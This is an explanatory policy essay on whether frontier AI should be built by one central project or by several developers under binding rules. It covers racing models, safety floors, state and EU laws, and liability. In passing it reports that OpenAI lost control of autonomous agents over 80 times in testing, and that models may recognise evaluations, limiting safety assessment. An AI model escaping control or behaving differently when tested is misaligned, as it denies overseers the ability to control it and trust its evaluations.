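# Regulating many AI developers instead of building one central AI project

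## One AI project or many developers under rules

A small number of companies, which policy writers call frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In mid-2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a comparison of institutions that could govern AI, put the number at perhaps four projects. These companies compete for customers, investors, researchers and chips, and several hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do, and more cheaply.

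People disagree about who should build such a thing. Some want a single project, one organization with the sole right to train the most capable AI models, whether one country runs it or several do. Others want regulated multipolar development, in which several independent developers stay at the frontier and public authorities enforce rules on all of them. ("Multipolar" comes from international relations, where it describes a world with several centers of power.)

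The United States has neither a central AI project nor binding rules for its many developers. Its leading developers compete under a voluntary accord signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the first deadlines: an external auditor at each company by the end of December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. On November 30, Dario Amodei, who runs the developer Anthropic, went further. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he wants federal law to require a risk assessment before each new training run, outside audits, and a regulator who can ban the release of a model found too dangerous. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that no new laws were passed in the eleven weeks after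 Amodei's first essay on the subject.

Centralization also has advocates. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, 2025). In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls for the government to take over the existing companies. A single project would end competition among the developers it replaced, but it would put enormous power in few hands. If rules can deal with the same problems while several developers continue their work, that concentration of power is unnecessary.

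### Four claims about many developers

The case for a single project comes down to four claims about what many developers do.

Competing AI developers race, meaning they cut safety effort or time to stay ahead. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson 2024), a research note from the institute Forethought, explains that each project gains by reaching a capability before its rivals, and that the gain may be large enough for it to neglect safety. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), suggests that racing would do the most harm when a leading developer's models are nearing some critical level. The developer may then want to pause while its staff test safeguards, but it has less room to do so when others are close behind.

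Developers also fail to coordinate when they would all prefer to slow down together but none can rely on the others to do so. Even a company that funds its safety work generously may be unable to stop, since stopping alone gives competitors the lead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the present situation as a race among actors who wish, "or claim to wish", to slow down and cannot. The qualification is fair, because it is easy to claim a wish that nobody can test. There is some sign that the wish is real, though. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow down together, and that the administration was suspicious of their motives.

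More AI projects also mean more attempts to build a powerful AI, and each attempt may produce a misaligned system, one with goals its makers did not intend. A commenter on Hadshar and Davidson's note compared these attempts to drawing balls from an urn that holds both aligned and misaligned systems. If each draw had an independent 5 percent chance of being misaligned, the chance of at least one misaligned system in four draws would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. The commenter stressed that more draws increase the risk even if nobody races, although racing makes it worse by raising the share of misaligned systems in the urn.

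Finally, any one developer can release a model that the others, or most informed judges, think should be held back, which is called unilateral release. When many developers have similar models, the most confident or least careful of them in effect makes the decision. If a developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run it, the release is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. Bostrom notes a commercial version of the problem, where one company may decline to build a harmful product and another may build it instead. Opinions on what is safe to release already differ inside single companies. Ya Libnan reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their employers' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released.

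### Why the balance of offense and defense may not settle the matter

Much of the argument over who should have powerful AI depends on whether attack or defense is easier. If an attacker with AI can do damage more easily than a defender with equally good AI can prevent it, every additional holder of the technology is another possible source of disaster, which is a simple argument for having few developers. If defense is easier, many holders can keep one another in check, and that argument for a single project is much weaker.

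Advocates of a single project can reply that the four problems are offense-independent, meaning they would persist even if defending against AI-enabled attacks were easier than attacking. A company under pressure would still skimp on testing its own system even if network defenders generally beat hackers, and two rival companies would still distrust each other's promises even if vaccines worked well against engineered viruses.

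Later sections test this claim problem by problem, but there is already reason to doubt it. The commenter who proposed the urn thought the argument depended on an assumption that human extinction and loss of control favor the attacker, so that one misaligned system does more harm than an aligned one can undo. If several well-aligned systems could reliably contain a misaligned one, the number of draws would matter much less. Something similar may be true of a released model that is dangerous mainly because it helps attackers.

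### The range between no rules and one builder

Most serious proposals lie somewhere between a free-for-all and a single builder. In order of increasing central control, the arrangements are roughly these:

- No rules specific to AI. Each developer decides what to train, how to test it and when to release it.
- Standards for all. Any company may train any model, provided it meets the same legal safety requirements as its competitors.
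- One body that must approve each large training run. Several developers remain, but each needs that body's consent before it trains a significantly more capable model.
- One project that trains the models while several companies adapt and sell them. The project also tests for safety, and it must share models close to its best with the companies.
- One project that does everything, from training to sales.

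Hadshar and Davidson suggest the approval body and the training-only project as ways to avoid the worst of both extremes. They also need a line between "several" and "one", and Davidson drew it in a reply to the commenter: development is centralized when only one project does pre-training. Pre-training is the first large training run, the expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a dataset. By this definition an approval body leaves development decentralized, however strict it is, while the training-only project counts as a single project even if dozens of companies sell its models. The line follows the worry about power, since it separates a world where several organizations can build the technology from a world where one can. (Davidson was answering the commenter's earlier remark that very strict regulation amounts to centralization anyway.)

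Rules can also unintentionally reduce the number of developers. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, arguing that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small firms cannot. If he is right, applying the standards to every developer would leave fewer at the frontier, though not necessarily only one.

Some advocates of a single project think AI development will become centralized whatever anyone prefers. Training costs keep rising. The leader might pull away for good through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human involvement. Governments may also step in for reasons of national security. Hadshar and Davidson accept that these pressures exist but not that they lead to a single project. Rising costs favor fewer projects, but if AGI earns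 more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both profit. A regulator could require a runaway leader to sell cheap access to its models, or to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power used for its best model. Governments already buy weapons from private contractors they don't own. The remedies for a runaway leader are the weakest part of this reply because they depend on a regulator who can still give orders to a company that has pulled far ahead.

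### Models for one project, and a rival that keeps companies

Proposals for a single project borrow from three precedents. The Manhattan Project, the secret wartime US program that built the atomic bomb, is the model for a national effort under government control. CERN, the European physics laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider, is the model for a laboratory that many countries own and operate together. Intelsat, an intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite network, is the model for a commercial venture in which member states invest and have votes roughly in proportion to their stakes. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts Intelsat to AGI. Its version would give the United States 52 percent of the votes and ban members from frontier training outside the project.

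A central AI project will have no rivals only if someone enforces a ban on them, so the ban matters as much as the project. As Bostrom points out, founding a joint laboratory does not remove its competitors; the Soviet Union responded to Intelsat by setting up a rival network, Intersputnik. Advocates of a central project therefore need some of the same laws and enforcement as advocates of regulation, and they need a treaty to extend the ban across borders.

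Bostrom's own proposal, the open global investment model, leaves AGI development to one or more corporations. They sell shares widely, so that individuals, pension funds and governments around the world, including rival powers, can own part of them. The model also includes protection against expropriation (seizure by a government), stronger corporate governance, a government framework for responsible development, and whatever international agreements prove desirable and feasible. In Bostrom's worked example, the classes of shares carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, and a cap of perhaps 20 percent limits any one country's holding. The host government can still block a product, or halt development until the company meets safety standards, but it gives up the option of nationalizing the firm.

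He argues that property law is old and well tested, unlike any institution governments might design for AGI, and that a rival state that owns shares has somewhat less reason to race or sabotage. The model could also start at once, because the companies already exist. He thinks it would be fairer than nationalization, too. The United States has about 4.2 percent of the world's people, and if they shared control equally while everyone else had none, the Gini coefficient (0 for perfect equality, 1 for total concentration) would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide stock ownership, and he expects taxes on AGI profits to widen the gap between the two figures. Both distributions are extremely unequal, so the feasibility argument seems stronger to me.

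Bostrom's open global investment model does not specify whether there should be one company or several. He says the choice depends on what AGI is like. If it is one more general-purpose technology, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices. If it carries extraordinary risks, such as a misaligned superintelligence, a close competitor takes away the time the leader needs for safeguards. To have a single firm, the government could license one company and refuse the rest. The model settles who owns the developers but leaves the four problems largely to government rules.

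### Five instruments

Five kinds of rule could act on the four problems while leaving several developers in place.

A binding standard is a safety requirement that every developer must meet by law. One example from Amodei's November essay is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to develop the next one. Amodei proposes that embedded evaluators check compliance. An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works inside a developer with access like an employee's.

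Liability is a developer's legal duty to pay for harm its model causes. It gives the developer a reason to take care without requiring approval in advance.

An information-sharing compact is an agreement among developers, or between developers and a government, to exchange findings on risks, incidents and progress. It lets each party see more of what the others are doing, but does not by itself require anyone to slow down.

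Licensing requires a developer to get permission before training, using or releasing a model. A company that only has to meet a standard can go ahead once it does, but a license applicant must wait for an authority to review and approve its case.

Under an international agreement, states commit to applying common limits to the developers on their territory. National law has only weak power over foreign developers, so any of the other four instruments may need the support of such an agreement.

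Bostrom argues that all of them may be too slow. Drafting and vetting regulations takes time, and written rules would fall behind if AI capabilities rose very quickly. He compares the situation to a military campaign, which depends on the judgment of commanders in the field, and suggests placing government representatives inside the companies or setting up a standing oversight board. A single project could also face delays, since an international one would have to wait for its treaty.

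### Three questions for each problem

Forethought researchers have reached different conclusions about whether one AI project would be better than many regulated developers. Hadshar and Davidson guess, with great uncertainty, that centralizing Western development would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A 2026 Forethought note tentatively favors an international project over regulated private companies, because a monopoly could reduce racing and leave more time to manage misalignment. Both positions weigh many considerations at once, so taking the problems one at a time, with the same three questions for each, makes it easier to see where they disagree.

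Some of what is called racing has causes other than the number of developers, and a single American project would not remove them. Hadshar and Davidson observe that teams inside one project might still race each other, and that a merger of American developers could prompt China to speed up.

A rule may not act on that cause. A law that requires tests before public release, for instance, does nothing about a system that escapes its makers' control while still in the laboratory. Amodei's proposal covers training and internal use as well as release, so as written it would apply to that case.

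Rules for many developers will always leave some of the problem unsolved, so the fair comparison is with a single project as governments would really run it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* warns that a central project without enough caution and security might damage national security more than the status quo does. Hadshar and Davidson think the gap between good and bad versions of either arrangement is much larger than the gap between the two arrangements. They add that good versions of both depend on the US government doing its job well, so a government too slow or too captured to write sound standards would probably also run a poor project.

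## Racing and binding safety standards

Racing is easiest to study as a game, because a game shows what each developer gains by cutting safety and therefore what a rule would have to change. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple game-theoretic model to study how much safety a rational team would give up to build the first powerful AI, and whether having more teams makes the result worse.

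### How competition lowers safety

In the model, n teams compete, and each has a random capability c between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels don't matter, since they never finish.

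The larger µ is, the more talent and resources count compared with skipping safety precautions. If µ is 1, a team that drops every precaution gains ground equal to the whole gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If µ is 10, it gains a tenth of that gap.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, where e stands for enmity. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins as long as nothing goes wrong, while a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

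Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when teams knew their own budgets but not how hard AI would be to build. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But one time in n the team would have won anyway, and then the cut raises the chance of disaster by 0.01 with no benefit to the team. Teams therefore gain by cutting safety until s falls to µ/(en).

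With µ and enmity (e) both equal to 1, four teams settle on a safety level of 0.25, so the winner causes a disaster three times in four. Two teams would settle on 0.5, as would four teams with half the enmity. A single team has no rivals and would choose total safety, which is the simplest form of the argument for a single project.

More information about teams' capabilities usually raises the risk of disaster. In another example, there are again four teams with enmity 1, but µ is 4, so capability counts for much more. If nobody knows any team's capability, all four choose total safety. If each team knows only its own, the weak ones take risks and the risk of disaster is 20 percent. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the risk is about 39 percent, because a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. The leader's safety level is then its lead over the second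 team divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1, which is total safety. A leader that is barely ahead therefore takes almost no precautions.

Adding teams can raise or lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5 and µ is 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent. If µ is 5, the same change lowers it from 3 percent to about 1, because only weak teams take risks with safety in that case, and a weak team rarely wins a large field. In most of the cases Armstrong and colleagues worked out, though, fewer teams meant less risk, and they suggested encouraging teams to merge.

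### Adding a legal minimum

Armstrong and colleagues didn't model regulation, but a minimum safety level is easy to add to their game. Suppose the law requires every team to choose a safety level of at least 0.9. Four teams with µ and e equal to 1 would otherwise drop to 0.25. Each would still like to undercut the others but can't, and none wants to exceed the minimum because it would fall behind. All four stay at 0.9, and the winner's risk of disaster is 10 percent instead of 75.

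More generally, the winner's risk can never exceed one minus the safety floor, and the number of teams no longer affects it. Forty teams without a floor would drop to a safety level of 0.025, but with the floor they would carry the same 10 percent risk as four teams.

The floor helps even more if the teams know one another's capabilities. If the leader is 0.05 ahead and enmity is 1, then without a floor it chooses a safety level of 0.05. With a floor, its rival can't go below 0.9, so the leader can choose a level of almost 0.95 and still finish first.

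The safety floor also benefits the teams themselves. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the same model, gives each team's expected payoff as a multiple of expected safety. At enmity 1 that multiple is 1/n, where n is the number of teams. With four teams, the floor raises each team's expected payoff from about 0.06 to about 0.23, even though each gives up the option of undercutting its rivals. A developer may therefore be sincere in asking for binding rules that it declines to follow alone.

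In this model, a single project would do even better, with no risk instead of 10 percent, because a lone team has no reason to hurry. A real project might have one, such as a foreign rival or a president who wants results before an election. If it settled on a safety level of 0.85, it would be more dangerous than four companies bound by the floor.

### What inspectors can measure

The safety level s is the probability that nothing goes badly wrong, and inspectors cannot measure it directly. A law can only require things they can observe, such as particular tests, documents, staff, or a share of computing power. Developers under pressure will save time on whatever the law leaves out. Suppose there are two independent kinds of disaster, those the required tests would catch and those they would miss. If the law keeps the probability of avoiding the first kind at 0.95, but haste lowers the probability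 of avoiding the second to 0.6, overall safety is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. The risk of disaster is then 43 percent, even though developers comply fully.

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California law and kept another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, to make its actual decisions. A company can have innocent reasons for keeping two frameworks, since legal documents need careful wording, but the one the state can enforce is then not the one that guides the company.

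### Racing in speed

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers can go faster only by being less safe, so a minimum safety standard ends the race. Real developers can also go faster by putting more chips into research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026), treats speed as a separate choice. In its model, three labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable during a dangerous period. The period runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower lab reaches each new level of capability knowing more about how to control it.

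For each of N labs, a month's delay is worth accepting only if it removes at least a fraction Nr + κ(N − 1)π of the accumulated risk, where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and π is the market prize as a share of everything the labs stand to gain. With Gan's values, this threshold is about 8.3 percent per month. If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, no lab gains an advantage by hurrying, and the threshold drops to 0.25 percent.

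Racing labs get through the period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, while labs under the common rule take 69 months with about a 6 percent chance.

Gan also tests something close to a safety floor, requiring every lab to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5. The labs respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be about 4 percent. The labs also speed up when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the improvement in Gan's calculations.

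These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent from an illustrative example by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and adjusted κ until the labs chose to spend half their computing power on research. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, a much smaller gain. The labs in the 25 percent safety case also serve no customers, because research and safety use all their computing power. Real companies would not behave that way, but the model puts no value on current revenue.

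The conclusion depends most on delay being useful. If safety knowledge did not grow with time, a slower pace would only add months of exposure, and in Gan's calibration even the common rule would not slow anyone. People who think alignment research needs the most capable models to make progress will therefore give less weight to the 69 months.

With a single project (N = 1), the hurdle in the formula is r, the same as under the common rule, so the project would move at the same pace as three companies under a binding speed limit. The limit would have to be enforced, though, because each company could still improve its position by secretly going faster, whereas a single project has no competitors to cheat.

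### Who cuts corners

Disaster hurts everyone in both models, whereas *To regulate or not* (Han et al., 2019) assumes that a setback hurts only the developer that skipped precautions. Developers in its model need a certain number of rounds of work to dominate some field of AI, and in each round they either take precautions or skip them. Precautions reduce a developer's payoff and slow its progress, but the more often a developer skips them, the more likely it is to suffer a setback.

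Whether a binding safety standard helps developers depends on how likely carelessness is to cause a setback. In a simple model of a two-developer race that ignores the expense of precautions, a careless developer works twice as fast as a careful one but loses the prize if it has a setback, and each developer cares about its winnings per round. Two careful developers then do better than two careless ones if a careless developer's chance of a setback is above 50 percent. But a developer facing a careful rival gains by being careless unless that chance is above 75 percent. Between 50 and 75 percent, a standard helps both developers, because both would prefer a careful race but each has a reason to be careless. Below 50 percent a standard only lowers their winnings, and above 75 percent two careful developers would stay careful without one.

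In this analysis, regulation looks unnecessary over much of the range, but only because no one's losses except the developers' are counted. If a careless system can also harm outsiders, a rule matters most where the developers' own risk is low, because they will never ask for one there.

The risk of being exposed as careless can partly substitute for regulation. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a chance that the market discovers which developers have been careless and refuses to adopt their products. Developers split the market in proportion to their speed, so a careless developer that is twice as fast as a careful rival takes two thirds of the market, instead of the half it would get by being careful. A 25 percent chance of exposure cancels that advantage, though the chance must be slightly higher if precautions are expensive. This modest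 level of detection might be enough for ordinary products, but it would deter carelessness much less where developers expect the prize for winning the race to be far larger than their sales along the way.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers a little evidence on how people behave in such games. Participants responded to their opponent's last move, answering unsafe moves in kind, and chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. Their attitudes to risk alone did not explain this pattern. The participants were not running companies, but if companies react the same way, the developer most in need of inspection is the one in third or fourth place. A binding minimum standard might also prevent some retaliation.

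### Competition that raises safety

In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson list three ways competition might improve safety as well as weaken it. Companies have a reason to scrutinize their competitors' systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. A single project would lose all three incentives. Hadshar and Davidson don't know whether these effects outweigh the pressure to cut corners, but they count them as a reason to think that several regulated projects would race less badly than critics fear.

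Anthropic has emphasized this idea more than any other company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls it the "Race to the Top". A company shows that some responsible practice is possible, and market-like forces then induce its competitors to copy it. He distinguishes this from building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. His best example is hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he reports, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

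Amodei concedes that although a leading company can do more to raise other companies' safety standards, being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He adds that a company that is not leading can still raise others' standards, but less powerfully.

Zvi uses that concession against him, arguing that if a company can set a good example from second place, setting an example is a weak reason to be first. Zvi also believes the practices at the "top" are still inadequate, so he thinks getting everyone to race to adopt them doesn't justify a strategy that also makes everyone race to superintelligence. He has a smaller worry about the hiring story. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name the practice because they think they should, which would give the rival company a false idea of how much recruits care.

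A more basic limit on the race to the top is that recruits and customers, like inspectors, can respond only to what they can see. The race should work well for published safety research and for product flaws that annoy customers, but badly for internal precautions against accidents that would mostly hurt other people. Amodei himself does not think it is enough, and Zvi quotes him saying that no one should trust large tech companies' self-regulation as a complete solution.

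### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company wants in place as its models become more capable. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the policy's pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

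The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves almost exactly this way when every team can see the others' capabilities, setting its safety level according to its lead. The change is bad news for voluntary standards because it came from the company that had argued hardest for them, and because it removed the protection when racing is worst, with several developers close together.

That is one decision by one company, though, and Anthropic has not given up on restraint. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Amodei's November 30 announcement that the company had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A voluntary standard can evidently produce some delay, but it gives competitors no assurance that the company will still delay next year.

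Would a law have made the difference? California's, the strictest then in force in the United States, probably would not have.

### Standards in force or agreed

California's SB 53 covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

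The company writes the framework itself, and nobody has to approve it. The law sets no minimum for how safe a model must be. The company may also weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have put its pause pledge in the framework and later removed it lawfully. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a company can be fined up to $1 million for failing to follow its own framework, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

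SB 53 is unusual in covering developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from this use, every three months by default. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), the attorney general enforces the penalties.

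New York's RAISE Act was at first stricter than California's law but ended up similar to it. An amendment adopted California's revenue threshold for large developers and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version also dropped a requirement for third-party audits. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Companies that only build applications on other developers' models are exempt, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance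 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to setting a minimum safety standard. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and developers of the most powerful ones must also evaluate them, reduce the serious risks they find, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. Requiring developers to reduce risk is stronger than requiring them to describe how they reduce it, although the act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. Its maximum fines also rise with a company's revenue. A developer with €20 billion in annual revenue could owe €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

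*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the voluntary White House Accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The six companies also promise to ensure their models don't hack into outside systems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or single testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and, for now, its own testing method.

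| Rule | Who must comply | What it covers | Penalty | Effect on racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Company's own framework, transparency reports, incidents, risks from internal use | Up to $1 million per violation | Makes safety efforts more visible; no floor or speed limit |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models available in New York | Safety plans, transparency reports, incidents | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Much the same as California |
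| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models; more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Evaluation, risk reduction, security, incidents | Up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | A partial floor; no speed limit |
| White House Accord | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, by choice | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | None | No floor or speed limit |

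None of the four restricts how fast a developer may go. Gan argues that the accord therefore will not slow the race, and that turning it into law would not change that, because each company would still gain as much from speeding up. Gan's model doesn't measure how good the audits are. Good audits might catch problems that no share of computing power would fix, so they could improve safety more than Gan allows, but they would not slow developers down.

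The sponsors of the state laws seem to agree that those laws are not enough. On September 3, 2026, sponsors of the California and New York laws and of Illinois's frontier AI safety law, SB 315, published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). In it, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues wrote that coordinated efforts to pace AI development are "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". They asked the companies to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify, because they expected AI to advance faster than legislation.

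### Proposals for a national standard

The heads of the three leading American labs have each proposed something more demanding. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares their plans to existing bodies. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants an equivalent of FINRA, the organization through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. The industry would pay for it, and it would begin with voluntary reviews before release, which could later become a condition for selling a model. Amodei's regulator would resemble the federal agency that certifies aircraft, and could block releases from the start. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wants an international forum led by the United States that would certify countries and companies. OpenAI has also called for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

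Hassabis's plan has the best chance of starting soon because it needs no new penalties at first, but it would also do the least to limit racing. Companies that fund the body they belong to may agree on a standard they all already meet, and a voluntary review gives a company that is behind no reason to wait for the result. If passing the review became a condition for entering the market, it would set a minimum standard for products, but companies could still race to build their next internal models.

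One of Amodei's principles, as Common Dreams summarizes it, would require companies to meet mandatory safety thresholds before they advanced their models further. A developer that wanted to go faster would first have to become safer. The rule would also need a regulator who could tell whether a company had met the threshold, which is the hardest form of the measurement problem.

Axios reports that critics of such plans share Sacks's worry about regulatory capture. Having fewer developers may be bad for prices and innovation, but it would not obviously make racing worse, since the race becomes safer with fewer teams in most versions of the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

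Congress seems unlikely to pass any of this. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. If all of them supported a strong AI bill, four Republican senators would be enough to get it past a filibuster. Overriding a veto by President Trump, who opposes binding rules, would take 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks it would be hard to win that many without weakening the bill until it was not especially useful.

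He is more hopeful about narrower measures that both parties like, such as protection for whistleblowers and mandatory incident reports to Congress. Many members of both parties also worry that China is stealing the weights of American models, so Congress could require companies to fix their security before they train anything more powerful. That requirement would affect racing.

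## Liability for harm

Courts can hold careless AI developers liable even if Congress passes no new law, because they already order people who harm others to pay compensation. This liability applies to every developer, and it does not require inspectors to visit laboratories or decide in advance what makes a model safe.

Suppose a company could spend $5 million on extra testing that would remove a 10 percent chance of $100 million in harm to other people. The testing would prevent $10 million in expected harm. A company that never pays for such harm will skip the testing, while one that always pays will do it. Liability works here even if regulators don't know the test exists, whereas a written standard would work only if it named the test.

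### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, the victim has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Economists usually count a precaution as reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. For a frontier model, the court would have to decide which tests a careful developer would have run, which is difficult because the field has few settled practices. Inspectors face much the same difficulty, although a court knows what went wrong.

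Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. A court still has to decide whether the developer's activity caused the harm and whether strict liability applies to that kind of activity. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples of activities it applies to. American law calls such activities abnormally dangerous, meaning that they are uncommon and can create large risks for others even when people take care. Weil argues that frontier AI development is also abnormally dangerous.

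The choice between negligence and strict liability affects how fast companies develop AI, as well as how carefully. A developer that has met the negligence standard doesn't pay for harm its models still cause, so liability gives it no reason to train fewer models or to wait. Under strict liability, it pays for that harm too. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil argues that current American law falls short because it requires provable negligence and tightly limits punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's actual loss).

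### When liability works better than regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell listed four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the people who cause harm can pay for it, whether they are likely to be sued, and what each system costs to run.

Developers know far more than any official about their own models, which favors liability. But this advantage is smaller than in most industries, because developers often don't know how safe their models are either. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its models' possible awareness of evaluations significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. A developer that can't tell which precautions work can't reliably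 choose the right ones, however much it would have to pay for an accident.

Developers can pay for ordinary accidents and even fairly expensive ones. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) mentions a $1.5 billion settlement that Anthropic agreed to in a class action, but no developer could pay for an engineered pandemic.

Victims can sue only if they know who harmed them. If a criminal consulted three chatbots before an attack, it may be impossible to tell which one enabled it. Outsiders learn of some incidents only if the company discloses them. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

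Liability is usually cheaper to administer than inspection, because courts act only after something goes wrong, while inspectors have to check everybody. The saving is large when there are millions of car drivers to check, but it matters very little when there are only a handful of frontier developers.

These conditions favor liability for modest harms that victims can trace, and regulation for catastrophes. But in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little about risks, and injurers who may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay have too little reason to take care.

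Legal scholars disagree about whether liability or regulation should come first. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until real regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the basic problem that developers impose risks on other people.

### A firm can lose only what it owns

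Suppose a new model has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion. If its developer is worth $1.3 trillion, that is the most its owners can lose, so their expected loss is at most $13 billion, or 13 percent of the expected harm.

Now suppose a $20 billion precaution would halve the chance of disaster. It would save the public $50 billion in expected harm but save the owners only $6.5 billion, so the owners would do better financially to skip it, even with strict liability and a court that never made a mistake. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes the general case, in which people who cannot pay in full for the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it.

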